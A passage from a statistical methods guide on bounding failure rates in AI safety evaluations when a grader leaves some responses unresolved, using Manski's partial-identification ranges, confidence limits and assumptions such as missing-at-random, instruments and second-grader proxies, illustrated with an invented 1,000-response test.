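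Broad categories can hide this problem. Suppose the 80 weapons responses that the invented grader refused were all about nerve agents, and the 120 it resolved were all about knives and guns. A single "weapons" category would contain plenty of resolved responses, so a program would calculate a 10% failure rate for it without any warning, even though that rate comes entirely from responses about knives and guns. Splitting the category would show that the grader resolved no responses about nerve agents, but narrower categories would each have fewer verdicts. Matching responses on the reason for the missing verdict would not solve this, because no resolved response has a refusal code.

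### Which way the bias runs

There are good reasons to expect unresolved responses to fail more often. A refusal is usually short and bland, whereas a harmful answer contains the dangerous material itself, so a grader is more likely to decline to judge it, or a safety filter to block it. A harmful answer is also likely to be longer, and long inputs accounted for many of the missing verdicts in AgentJudgeBench and the dental study.

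*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support. The study asked language models to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language. In three datasets, the texts that the models wrongly refused to rewrite were generally more toxic than average, with a few exceptions for Mistral 7B and Gemma2 9B. Rewriting differs from grading, but both require a model to read offensive text for a harmless purpose.

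Abstentions may have a similar effect when failures are rare. If about 98% of resolved responses are non-failures, most of the test is easy to classify as safe, and a response ambiguous enough to make the grader abstain is probably more likely than average to be a failure.

Grader refusals caused by the prompt can have the opposite effect. The evaluated model may reliably refuse the same requests that alarm the grader into stopping, so the unresolved responses could be among the safest in the test. This depends on the model. The model Menezes and colleagues trained refused 97% of 218 harmful prompts, but one of the models they compared it with refused only 3%. An obviously harmful prompt gives almost no reason to expect a safe response from the second model.

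Graders also refuse harmless material, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the COVID-19 research passages in tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues. The chat models that Menezes and colleagues compared refused between 5% and 21% of 184 legitimate prompts, some of them on sensitive subjects. If a grader is similarly oversensitive, many of the responses it refuses to grade will not be failures.

However, the resolved-only rate can understate the true failure rate by much more than it can overstate it. In the invented evaluation, it can be at most about 0.2 percentage points too high, but in World B it is little more than a quarter of the true rate. It is therefore not enough for a developer to show that most unresolved responses are harmless. Even if 60 of the 100 were harmless, the other 40 would raise the failure rate to 6.0%, above the release threshold.

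## What failure rates are possible if nothing is assumed about the unresolved items?

Evaluators who know nothing about the unresolved responses can still rule out most failure rates. In the invented evaluation, the failure rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 12.0%. This is the no-assumption range. It assumes nothing about the unresolved responses, but it does assume that every verdict is correct.

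### Deriving the range

The economist Charles Manski worked out this range in the late 1980s for surveys in which some people do not answer. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, splits the overall rate into the same two parts as before, r × f for the resolved responses and (1 − r) × u for the unresolved ones. Setting u, the unknown failure rate among unresolved responses, to 0 gives the lowest possible overall rate, and setting it to 1 gives the highest:

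r × f ≤ failure rate ≤ r × f + (1 − r)

The lower end of the range is the number of graded failures divided by the total number of items. The upper end counts every unresolved item as a failure too. The width of the range is the unresolved share, 1 − r.

Manski points out that the width of this range does not depend on the outcome being studied. If a grader leaves 10% of responses unresolved in a pilot test, the evaluator can expect the final range to be about 10 percentage points wide, whether the model is safe or dangerous.

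His own example was a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 now had a home. That is 33% of the men they found, but the figure for all 106 could be anything from 20% (21/106) to 59% (63/106).

The method also works for scores if the scale has a minimum and a maximum. The width of the range is the unresolved share multiplied by the length of the scale. In the Brazilian-Portuguese evaluation by Menezes and colleagues, the grader refused to score two of six safety prompts and scored the rest from 1 to 10, so each model's average over all six prompts has a range 3 points wide. A model that averaged 9.75 on the four graded prompts could have a true average from 6.8 to 9.8. For a model that averaged 9.00, the range is 6.3 to 9.3.

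### Every rate in the range fits the log

The no-assumption range is sharp in the statistical sense: every value in it is compatible with the data, so it can't be shortened without more information. If k of the unresolved responses are failures, the failure rate is (20 + k)/1,000, and the log is the same for every whole number k from 0 to 100. World A and World B in the previous section are the cases k = 2 and k = 60.

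*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) derives the same range differently, starting from the chance that each kind of outcome gets recorded. In the invented evaluation, graded failures are 2% of all responses. If the true failure rate is 8%, the grader must have resolved a quarter of the failures. The table applies the same reasoning to other rates.

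| True failure rate | Share of failures the grader resolved | Share of non-failures the grader resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 100% | 89.8% |
| 2.2% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| 5.0% | 40.0% | 92.6% |
| 8.0% | 25.0% | 95.7% |
| 12.0% | 16.7% | 100% |

Without assumptions about the unresolved items, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 12.0%. A lower rate would mean the grader had resolved more failures than there were, and a higher rate would mean it had resolved more non-failures than there were.

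The derivation does not make any of these rates more likely than another, so the midpoint, 7.0%, is not an estimate of the failure rate. The range helps readers interpret a single reported rate, because anyone who reports one has in effect chosen a value of u.

Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, calculate the possible range for a survey of young Americans. Of the 6,812 people sampled, 18.4% had no recorded employment status for 1991, so the employment rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. The survey's official weights gave 79.6%, which is correct only if 86.7% of the people with missing answers had jobs, compared with 78.0% of those who answered. Similarly, a developer that reported a 3.0% failure rate in the invented evaluation would be assuming that 10 of the 100 unresolved responses were failures.

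Evaluators can calculate a separate range for each prompt category. The table uses the version of the example in which most unresolved responses concern weapons.

| Prompts | Failures | Non-failures | Unresolved | No-assumption range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 12 | 108 | 80 | 6.0% to 46.0% |
| All others | 8 | 772 | 20 | 1.0% to 3.5% |
| Whole test | 20 | 880 | 100 | 2.0% to 12.0% |

Splitting the test by category shows that most of the uncertainty is in the weapons prompts. The failure rate on the other prompts is at most 3.5%, whatever the unresolved responses contain, but the rate on weapons prompts could fall anywhere in a wide range. The overall range is still 2.0% to 12.0%, because the bounds for the two categories, weighted by size, average to those figures.

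### A bigger test does not shorten the range

Ten times as many responses in the same proportions would still give a range of 2.0% to 12.0%.

Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data*, study procedures that give valid confidence intervals for an average whatever the reason for the missing values. They prove that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, no such procedure can guarantee an interval shorter than the missing share, however large the sample. This holds even when the values are missing completely at random, because the procedure cannot detect that and must allow for other explanations that fit the data equally well.

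The range narrows only if the unresolved share falls. In the example, each recovered verdict narrows it by 0.1 percentage points. A verdict of "failure" raises the lower end, and a verdict of "non-failure" lowers the upper end. If simple repairs to unreadable output recovered 64 of the 100 missing verdicts, the range would be 3.6 points wide. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore usually learn more by resolving the responses it already has than by adding prompts.

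### Comparing two models

Unresolved responses are a bigger problem when comparing two models, because both can have them. Suppose a second model answers the same 1,000 prompts and the grader leaves only 2% of its responses unresolved.

| | Developer's model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Graded failures | 20 | 40 |
| Graded non-failures | 880 | 940 |
| Unresolved | 100 | 20 |
| Resolved-only rate | 2.2% | 4.1% |
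| No-assumption range | 2.0% to 12.0% | 4.0% to 6.0% |

By the resolved-only rates, the developer's model fails about half as often as its rival. But this ranking depends on the unresolved responses. The comparison most favourable to the developer pairs the bottom of its own range with the top of its rival's, and the least favourable comparison does the reverse:

lowest difference = 2.0% − 6.0% = −4.0 points

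highest difference = 12.0% − 4.0% = +8.0 points

The developer's model could have a failure rate anywhere from 4 percentage points lower than its rival's to 8 points higher. This range is 12 points wide, the sum of the two models' unresolved shares. In World B, the developer's model has a true failure rate of 8.0%, which is higher than the rival's highest possible rate.

As Manski notes, the widths always add in this way, but the range may still lie entirely on one side of zero. If the rival had 130 graded failures and 20 unresolved responses, its range would be 13.0% to 15.0%. The developer's model would then have a failure rate at least 1 percentage point lower, even if all 100 of its unresolved responses were failures.

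Missing outcomes can completely undermine a comparison, as they do in the Minneapolis study. The researchers found 14 of the 31 women they had interviewed, and 3 of the 14 had a home. Among the people they found, 33% of men and 21% of women had a home. If nothing is assumed about the people they didn't find, the rate among all the men interviewed could be anywhere from 45 points lower than the women's to 50 points higher.

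The rule that widths add has one exception. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares successive versions of a language model using scores from a grader, and gives each unavailable score its full possible range rather than recording it as zero. If two versions give exactly the same response to the same prompt, the score for that response cancels out of the difference between the versions, even if it is missing.

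Suppose that 15 of the rival's 20 unresolved responses are word-for-word the same as the developer's model's responses to the same prompts, perhaps because both models wrote "I can't help with that." Then only 85 unresolved responses from the developer's model and 5 from its rival could affect the difference. Its range would shrink from 12 points to 9, from −2.5 to +6.5. The responses must match as well as the prompts, since one model may have given a harmful answer where the other refused.

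### Adding sampling error

The range of 2.0% to 12.0% describes only these 1,000 responses. If evaluators treat the responses as a sample, both ends of the range are estimates with sampling error.

Horowitz and Manski rewrite the two ends of the range as proportions of all items. The lower end is the share that the grader labelled as failures, here 20/1,000. The upper end is one minus the share that it labelled as non-failures, here 120/1,000. An evaluator can therefore put a standard binomial confidence limit on each.

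The exact version, known as the Clopper-Pearson limit, works well for rare events. It gives a combined interval of 1.3% to 13.8%. The lower limit is the proportion at which only 5% of samples of 1,000 would contain 20 or more graded failures. The upper limit is the proportion at which only 5% would contain 120 or fewer responses that are either graded failures or unresolved. The usual interval for the resolved-only rate, 1.4% to 3.4%, has almost the same lower limit but leaves out most of the uncertainty above it.

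Sampling error adds 2.5 points to a range that was already 10 points wide. With 10,000 responses in the same proportions, the interval would run from 1.8% to 12.5%. Horowitz and Manski found a similar imbalance in the employment survey and concluded that sampling error is usually a smaller problem than missing data, unless the sample is small or almost everyone answers.

### When a one-sided limit is right

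The interval can have 95% confidence even though the calculation above allowed a 5% chance of error at each end, which seems to add up to 10%. Imbens and Manski (2004) explain why in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*.

An interval can be meant to contain either the whole no-assumption range or just the true failure rate, which is a single number somewhere in that range. To contain the whole range, the interval must cover both of its ends at once. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each end achieves this and gives an interval of 1.2% to 14.2% in the example.

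Containing the true rate is easier. If the range is wide, the true rate can be close to only one end. If the true rate is 12.0%, for example, sampling error might put the upper limit below that, but it will almost never push the lower limit from around 2% to above 12%. Because only one of these errors is realistic, each end can have the full 5% error probability. In the normal approximation, the limits therefore use the one-sided critical value of 1.64 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

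The argument for using 1.64 fails when the range is very narrow. With no unresolved responses, the two ends coincide and the true rate can fall outside the interval on either side, so 1.64 would give only 90% confidence. Using 1.64 only when verdicts are missing would also make the interval shorter with a few missing than with none, although missing verdicts should widen it.

Imbens and Manski therefore let the critical value c depend on the width:

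Φ(c + width / SE) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and SE is the larger of the standard errors at the two ends. The table shows the result for a test of 1,000 responses with 20 graded failures.

| Unresolved responses | Critical value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.64 |

The one-sided value is accurate once the width is about twice the standard error. In a test of this size, that takes only ten unresolved responses.

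*More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye 2007, a draft of a paper published in 2009) later showed that the proof relies on a hidden condition. The method needs an unusually accurate estimate of the width when the true width is close to zero. Stoye's corrected interval works without such an estimate. It treats very small estimated widths as zero when setting the critical values and allows for correlation between the errors at the two ends.

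The original condition holds for missing verdicts because, if a grader never leaves anything unresolved, every sample will contain zero unresolved items and the estimated width will be exactly right. Evaluators can therefore use the Imbens and Manski interval for the basic range. Stoye's correction matters if they estimate the two ends another way, such as from separate sets of data.

A one-sided limit is also right, whatever the width, if the evaluator decided in advance to report only an upper limit. For example, a developer that only needs to know how high the failure rate could be can report an upper limit of 13.8% with 95% confidence.

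### A fixed set of prompts or a wider population

Whether to add sampling error depends on what the failure rate is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

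The same distinction applies to failure rates, with one further case, because an evaluator may care only about the responses already collected.

| What the rate describes | What could have been different | Result for the invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 responses | Nothing | 2.0% to 12.0% |
| The same 1,000 prompts, run again | The responses and verdicts | At most 1.3% to 13.8% |
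| All prompts of the kind tested | The prompts, responses and verdicts | 1.3% to 13.8% |

For a fixed set of prompts, the ordinary interval is wider than necessary because it includes the variation from choosing prompts, although every rerun would use the same ones. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares two methods on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The simple method gave much wider intervals for accuracy than a method that took the fixed questions into account. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

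A release decision concerns requests that users have not yet sent, so the wider population is usually the relevant one. But the binomial limits assume that the test prompts are a random sample from that population. Prompts that red-teamers write by hand to find weaknesses are not a random sample of any population. For such prompts, the range of 1.3% to 13.8% is best understood as applying to a hypothetical population of similar prompts. Users' real requests may have a different failure rate and a different unresolved share.

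### No observed failures

Safety evaluations of strong models often find no failures. Suppose the grader had labelled 900 of the 1,000 responses as non-failures and left the other 100 unresolved. The no-assumption range for the failure rate would be 0% to 10%.

Many common formulas break down here. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, collapse to a single point at zero when every observation is zero. The exact binomial method still works. With no failures in n independent responses, all of them resolved, the one-sided 95% upper limit is

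1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a grader finds no failures in n responses, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n. If 100 of 1,000 responses are unresolved and the rest contain no failures, an evaluator who left out the unresolved responses would use n = 900 and report a failure rate below 0.33%. Counting all 100 unresolved responses as failures gives an upper limit of 11.7%, about 35 times higher.

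If a test of 1,000 responses finds no failures, a single unresolved response raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.30% to 0.47%. Under a standard as strict as the 0.1% that AILuminate requires for its top grade, one unresolved response per thousand could account for all the failures allowed. Without an assumption about the missing verdicts, even a larger test with the same unresolved share could not show that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

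### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Evaluators often run each prompt several times, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently. Suppose the 1,000 responses came from 100 prompts, each run ten times. The no-assumption range for those responses would still be 2.0% to 12.0%, but the sampling error could be much larger.

In the extreme case, every run of a prompt has the same outcome. Two prompts always produce failures, ten always go unresolved and 88 always produce non-failures. The test then contains only 100 independent observations, and the exact limits for the wider population are 0.4% and 18.7% instead of 1.3% and 13.8%. If the evaluator cares only about these 100 prompts, the range stays at 2.0% to 12.0%, because the outcomes don't vary between runs of the same prompt.

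Real tests fall somewhere between these cases. NIST reports that a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one with questions about simple tables and the other about logical validity. The models were more consistent across attempts on the table questions, so repeating those questions would have added less information.

*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025), which considers human ratings of messages from the same conversation, warns that a confidence interval is invalid if it treats related messages as independent, even after an adjustment for missing ratings. Repeated runs of the same prompt raise a related problem, and a simple remedy is to treat each prompt as one observation. For each prompt, the evaluator calculates the share of runs graded as failures and the share either graded as failures or left unresolved.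 The averages of these two shares over all prompts are the ends of the range, and their variation between prompts gives the standard errors.

### Is the range too wide to use?

Many people will complain that a range of 2.0% to 12.0% doesn't help them decide anything, and ranges of this kind have met that complaint before. Horowitz and Manski trace them back to a 1954 review of the Kinsey report on sexual behavior, in which the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey used them to show the possible effects of people refusing to take part. Later researchers did not pursue the idea, and Manski suggests this was partly because of the conventional wisdom that such bounds are hard to estimate and "rarely informative".

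The no-assumption range is as wide as the unresolved share, so it is more informative when fewer items are unresolved. In the test of office agents by Zhou and colleagues, only 2.0% of runs were inconclusive. The range is 68.0% to 70.0%, which is too narrow for the true rate's position within it to change anyone's view of those agents. In contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no usable label on 42% of its calls for one JudgeSense task. A safety evaluation with that unresolved share would have a range 42 points wide, and both the range and the evaluation would be nearly useless.

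A better objection is that the ends of the range are implausible. For the failure rate to be 12.0%, the grader must have resolved every non-failure and only one in six failures. Few evaluators would believe that, and most would be right not to. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) quotes Kyle Stanford's philosophical version of this objection, which is that most thinkers see no reason to believe as little as possible when the evidence entitles them to believe more.

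But the evidence that makes 12.0% implausible comes from knowledge of the grader, such as the reasons it gave for refusing, rather than from the verdicts, and other people may interpret that knowledge differently. Manski argues that conclusions from weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while those that need strong assumptions may provoke sharp disputes. A developer and its harshest critic can both accept a range of 2.0% to 12.0%. If the developer then argues for a narrower range, the critic can see which assumption it has added. Reporting only the 2.2% rate among resolved items hides the assumption behind it.

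Some unresolved responses may have no definite true label, because reasonable people would disagree about whether they are harmful. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends a similar range for ambiguous texts, covering every result that some defensible set of labels would produce. Averaging over the possible labels would give a single number, but that number would depend on how much weight the researcher gave each interpretation.

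Evaluators who need a narrower range have to obtain more labels or defend an assumption. In tests based on real customer-service conversations, Chen and colleagues made their ranges about 89% narrower by having language models assess each conversation. They had to assume that, among customers with the same true rating and recorded features, the model's assessment was unrelated to whether the customer had left a rating.

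## Which assumptions narrow the range, and what does each one cost?

Evaluators can narrow the range of 2.0% to 12.0% without collecting more data by making assumptions about the 100 unresolved responses. The more they assume, the less believable their conclusions become, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. The full range requires no such assumptions, while a single figure such as 2.2% requires the strongest kind, an exact value for u, the failure rate among unresolved responses.

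Adding a second assumption to a first can't make a conclusion more credible, because both assumptions must then be true. This law of decreasing credibility doesn't rank unrelated assumptions, and Manski treats credibility as subjective and a matter of degree. Readers therefore have to judge each assumption for themselves, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each one shrinks the range. The table shows these reductions for the invented evaluation.

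| Assumption about the unresolved responses | Possible failure rates | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% to 12.0% | 10.0 |
| They fail at least as often as resolved ones | 2.2% to 12.0% | 9.8 |
| At most 20% of them are failures | 2.0% to 4.0% | 2.0 |
| They fail no more often than resolved ones | 2.0% to 2.2% | 0.2 |
| Their verdicts are missing at random within two risk categories | 3.0% | 0 |
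| They fail exactly as often as resolved ones | 2.2% | 0 |

Some of these assumptions contradict each other. For example, 3.0% lies outside the range of 2.0% to 2.2%, so an evaluator can't accept both results.

### One-sided assumptions

The weakest assumption in the table is that unresolved responses fail at least as often as resolved ones. With r for the share resolved and f for the failure rate among resolved responses, u can then be anything from f to 1:

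f ≤ failure rate ≤ r × f + (1 − r)

Assuming that unresolved items fail at least as often as resolved ones raises the lower end from 2.0% to the resolved-only rate of 2.2% and leaves the upper end at 12.0%. The assumption is often plausible because, as discussed earlier, harmful text can itself cause a grader to leave an item unresolved. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) describes a similar pattern in medical studies, where the missing data that most threaten a conclusion typically run in one direction, with sicker patients less likely to have complete records. In the paper's own example, assuming a direction also narrowed the range only slightly.

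This assumption would be false if the grader refused to grade responses because the prompts were alarming, and the evaluated model had also refused those prompts. All 100 unresolved responses would then be harmless, and the true rate would be 2.0%, just below the assumed range.

The reverse assumption, that unresolved responses fail no more often than resolved ones, is much more powerful:

r × f ≤ failure rate ≤ f

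This assumption gives a range of 2.0% to 2.2%, which passes comfortably. But it is false in World B, where 60 of the 100 unresolved responses are failures and the true rate is 8.0%. A developer would need good evidence about why the verdicts were missing before relying on the assumption.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) narrows its range with an assumption based on evidence about who got tested. By April 6, 2020, health authorities had tested only 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy, so almost any infection rate was consistent with the test results alone. But most places tested only people who had symptoms or had been near a confirmed case, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were infected no more often than tested people. This lowered the highest possible infection rate from nearly 100% to 52% in Illinois, 65%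 in New York and 51% in Italy. The ranges were still wide, but the assumption was based on a known testing rule. Few evaluators know as much about why their grader leaves items unresolved.

Errors in the observed results also carry over to the missing ones, as the pandemic example shows. Manski and Molinari allowed for 10% to 40% of negative tests being wrong, which raised the possible infection rate among tested people and therefore the limit for untested people. In the invented evaluation, if up to 1% of the 880 graded non-failures were really failures, the failure rate among resolved responses could be as high as 3.2%, which would raise the upper end of the range from 2.2% to 3.2%.

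### A cap on failures among unresolved items

An evaluator may not know whether unresolved responses fail more or less often than others but still doubt that most of them are failures. If c is the highest failure rate the evaluator considers possible among them, then

r × f ≤ failure rate ≤ r × f + (1 − r) × c

Capping the assumed failure rate among unresolved responses at 20% gives an overall range of 2.0% to 4.0%, and a 50% cap gives 2.0% to 7.0%. If we also assume that unresolved responses fail at least as often as resolved ones, the 20% cap gives 2.2% to 4.0%. These caps are a case of the general formula in Manski's *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022) for restricting the average of a missing group to any chosen set of values.

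A cap on the failure rate among unresolved responses is hard to justify, because it can't be derived from the grader's verdicts. Suppose people had read 100 unresolved responses from the previous version of the model and found 12 failures. A cap of 20% would leave some room for chance and for small differences between versions. The cap would be wrong if the new model had started to comply with requests that the old one refused, a change that safety evaluations are supposed to detect.

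A cap is also more believable if the developer chose it before seeing the counts. A developer that has already seen them knows that a 20% cap keeps the whole range below the 5% threshold and a 50% cap does not, so critics will reasonably ask whether it would have chosen 20% beforehand.

### Missing at random within categories

Evaluators can get a single estimate by assuming that verdicts are missing at random within each category of prompts, which means that resolved and unresolved responses in the same category fail equally often. Suppose they sort the prompts by risk instead of by topic, as in the earlier weapons example, and the overall counts stay the same.

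| Prompts | Failures | Non-failures | Unresolved | Resolved-only rate | No-assumption range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk (200) | 15 | 105 | 80 | 12.5% | 7.5% to 47.5% |
| All others (800) | 5 | 775 | 20 | 0.6% | 0.6% to 3.1% |
| Whole test (1,000) | 20 | 880 | 100 | 2.2% | 2.0% to 12.0% |

As with the weapons split, the overall no-assumption range stays the same, but nearly half of the high-risk responses could be failures.

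With the added assumption, the overall rate is the average of the resolved-only rates, weighted by each category's share of all responses:

failure rate = sum over categories of (share of all responses × failure rate among resolved responses)

= 0.2 × 12.5% + 0.8 × 0.64% = 3.0%

The estimate is higher than the resolved-only rate of 2.2% because high-risk prompts make up 20% of the test but only 13% of the verdicts.

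There are two common ways to do this calculation. Weighting counts each graded response as more than one, to cover similar responses that have no verdict. Each graded high-risk response counts as 200/120, or 1.67, responses and each of the others as 800/780, or 1.03, so the 20 graded failures count as about 30. Imputation fills in the missing labels at each category's failure rate, which adds 10 failures among the 80 unresolved high-risk responses and about 0.1 among the other 20. Both methods give 3.0% because both assume that unresolved responses fail at the same rate as graded ones in the same category.

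An ordinary 95% confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the 3.0% because it covers only sampling error and is calculated as if the assumption were true. The interval runs from about 1.7% to 4.3%, entirely below the threshold. But if the grader had refused to score high-risk responses because they contained working instructions, half of the 80 might be failures, and the true rate would then be about 6.0%. Manski classes the assumption as one that the data can never refute, so a larger test would not reveal the mistake.

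Official statistics have the same weakness. The US Census Bureau fills in missing incomes by copying answers from people with similar recorded characteristics. This method gave a family poverty rate of 17.6% for 2011, but Manski calculates that the rate could be anywhere from 13.9% to 33.9% if nothing is assumed about the missing incomes. He also quotes the Bureau as saying of a housing survey that it "does not know how close the imputed values are to the actual values".

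The estimate also depends on the choice of categories. Sorting by topic, with the weapons counts used earlier, gives 2.8%, sorting by risk gives 3.0%, and not sorting gives 2.2%. Evaluators should choose the categories before they see the verdicts, based on what is likely to affect both the grader's behavior and the failure rate. Finer categories can make the assumption more believable, but only if each has enough verdicts.

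A one-sided assumption also has a different meaning when applied within risk categories. If unresolved responses fail no more often than resolved ones within each category, the overall failure rate can be as high as 3.0%. Applying the same assumption to the whole test lowers the limit to 2.2%. The whole-test assumption can be false even when the category assumption is true, because so many of the unresolved responses are to high-risk prompts.

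### Random for some causes but not others

An evaluator may doubt that refusals are random but still believe that network failures are. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, show how to use this distinction. They assume that items missing for harmless reasons are a random sample of all items, and assume nothing about the other missing items.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 unresolved responses lack a verdict because calls to the grader failed at random, and the grader refused to score the other 40. Apart from chance variation, removing a random 60 responses leaves the failure rate unchanged. The evaluator can therefore calculate the no-assumption range for the remaining 940:

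20/940 ≤ failure rate ≤ (20 + 40)/940

This gives a range of 2.1% to 6.4%, less than half the original width. Applying the resolved-only rate of 2.2% to the 60 lost responses would be a mistake, because the grader would have refused some of them if the calls had gone through.

Jiang and Ding applied the method to a survey of HIV in rural Malawi, where 29% to 42% of participants had no recorded HIV status, depending on the year. They assumed that lost test results, temporary absences and moves were unrelated to HIV among people of the same sex and region, but made no such assumption about refusals or hospital stays. An earlier analysis that ignored why statuses were missing had put the infection rate for women in the north in 2006 between 4.7% and 23.7%. Jiang and Ding put it between 5.8% and 6.7%. This was their largest improvement, but most of the ranges shrank by more than half.

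They acknowledge that absence might be related to HIV, and suggest repeating the analysis with different reasons treated as random. Time-outs in a safety evaluation may not be random either. A long, detailed answer to a harmful request may take the grader longer to process than a one-line refusal, so the grader would time out more often on safety failures. Random grader failures are less of a problem because evaluators can usually run those calls again.

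### Variables that affect only whether a verdict arrives

We can also narrow the range with what economists call an instrumental variable, which here means something that changes how often the grader gives a verdict but is unrelated to whether responses are failures. Different wordings of the grading instructions could serve as one, since Bellibatlu and colleagues note that rewording can change whether a grader answers at all.

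Suppose a program had assigned each of the 1,000 responses at random to one of two wordings.

| Wording | Failures | Non-failures | Unresolved | No-assumption range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (500 responses) | 8 | 407 | 85 | 1.6% to 18.6% |
| B (500 responses) | 12 | 473 | 15 | 2.4% to 5.4% |

Random assignment means that both halves have the same underlying failure rate, so that rate must lie in both ranges:

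highest lower end ≤ failure rate ≤ lowest upper end

The result is 2.4% to 5.4%. Both ends come from wording B, which has the narrowest range, but the narrowest range does not always set both ends. In an example from Manski, data from three doctors put a survival rate between 40% and 70%, between 20% and 60%, and between 50% and 100%. If all three doctors' patients have the same survival rate, it must be between 50% and 60%, and neither limit comes from the first doctor's range, which is the narrowest.

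Unlike missingness at random, this assumption can sometimes be proved wrong. If the gap between the two ranges is too large to be due to chance, then either the two halves had different failure rates or some verdicts were wrong. But overlapping ranges do not prove the assumption true.

The assumption would be false if the assignment were not random. For example, an evaluator might have switched from wording A to wording B halfway through, just as the test moved to harder prompts. The calculation also needs correct verdicts under both wordings, and Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording can change the verdict as well as whether the grader reaches one. Sampling error is larger too, because each half has only 500 responses. With the exact limits used earlier, the figures for wording B become about 1.4% to 7.4%.

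If evaluators can still run the grader, it is better to use both wordings on every response. A response would then go unresolved only if both wordings failed to produce a verdict. An instrumental variable is more useful for old logs, when nobody can run the test again.

### A second grader as a proxy

When the first grader gives no verdict, evaluators often use a second one. Its label is a proxy, which means it is related to the true label but may be wrong. Suppose a second grader labels all 1,000 responses.

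| First grader's verdict | Responses | Second grader says failure | Second grader says non-failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Non-failure | 880 | 44 | 836 |
| Unresolved | 100 | 35 | 65 |

The simplest approach is to accept the second grader's labels for the 100 unresolved responses. This adds 35 failures and gives an overall rate of 5.5%.

A second approach treats the label as a recorded feature and assumes that verdicts are missing at random among responses with the same label. Among resolved responses, 16 of the 60 labelled as failures really were failures, as were 4 of the 840 labelled as non-failures. Applying these rates to the unresolved responses adds about 10 failures and gives an overall failure rate of 3.0%.

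The weak shadow variable method of Chen and colleagues uses a different assumption. Among responses with the same true label and recorded features, it requires the proxy to be unrelated to whether the first grader gave a verdict. In the symbols used earlier, with F for the second grader's label,

P(F | Y, X, M = 1) = P(F | Y, X, M = 0)

The second grader can make many mistakes, as long as it makes them equally often on resolved and unresolved responses. The calculation then has three steps.

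1. Measure the second grader on resolved responses. It detects 16 of 20 failures (80%) and raises false alarms on 44 of 880 non-failures (5%).
2. Assume that both rates also hold for the unresolved responses. If k of those 100 are failures, the second grader should label 0.8k + 0.05(100 − k) of them as failures.
3. Set this equal to the 35 it actually labelled as failures. The solution is k = 40.

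The overall failure rate is then 60/1,000, or 6.0%. The three approaches give 5.5%, 3.0% and 6.0% from the same labels, and these figures fall on both sides of the release threshold. The second approach gives the lowest figure because it assumes that a "failure" label is right only 27% of the time, as it was among the resolved responses, where failures were rare. If failures are more common among the unresolved responses, a "failure" label is right more often than that.

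The method gives a single answer here because there are two possible true labels and the proxy separates them. With a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no proxy leaves too many unknowns for one solution. In that case, Chen and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for minimizing or maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, to find the lowest and highest average ratings compatible with the proxy. They call the proxy "weak" because it need not be good enough to determine a single answer.

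The researchers tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com. People had already rated every conversation from 1 to 5, so the true average was known. Language models played customers with different personalities and estimated the chance that each would leave a rating. The researchers used those chances to decide which ratings to hide. Other language models, given 12 different prompts, then read the conversations and supplied proxy labels.

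Without the proxies, the range of possible average ratings spanned 2.05 points on the five-point scale. With them, the range was 0.23 points wide on average, and its midpoint was off by an average of 0.06 points. The proxies predicted individual ratings fairly poorly, with average correlations between 0.29 and 0.39. Prompts with a yes-or-no question about whether the customer's problem was resolved produced the narrowest ranges, averaging 0.16 points. Prompts to imitate a particular customer sometimes predicted ratings better, but they were also more likely to pick up traits that affected whether the customer left a rating, which would break the assumption.

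The assumption was close to true in these experiments. Among conversations with the same rating, the chance of leaving a rating differed by less than 4.5 percentage points between proxy labels. But models simulated the missing ratings, and a customer's decision to leave a rating is quite different from a grader's refusal. Two safety graders assess the same response, so whatever makes the first refuse may also make the second err.

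Suppose the unresolved responses are unusually ambiguous, and the second grader wrongly labels 25% of the non-failures among them as failures, instead of 5%. Its 35 "failure" labels would then imply about 18 failures, and the overall rate would be 3.8% instead of 6.0%. Chen and colleagues provide a version of the method that allows the assumption to fail by a stated amount, but it gives a wider range.

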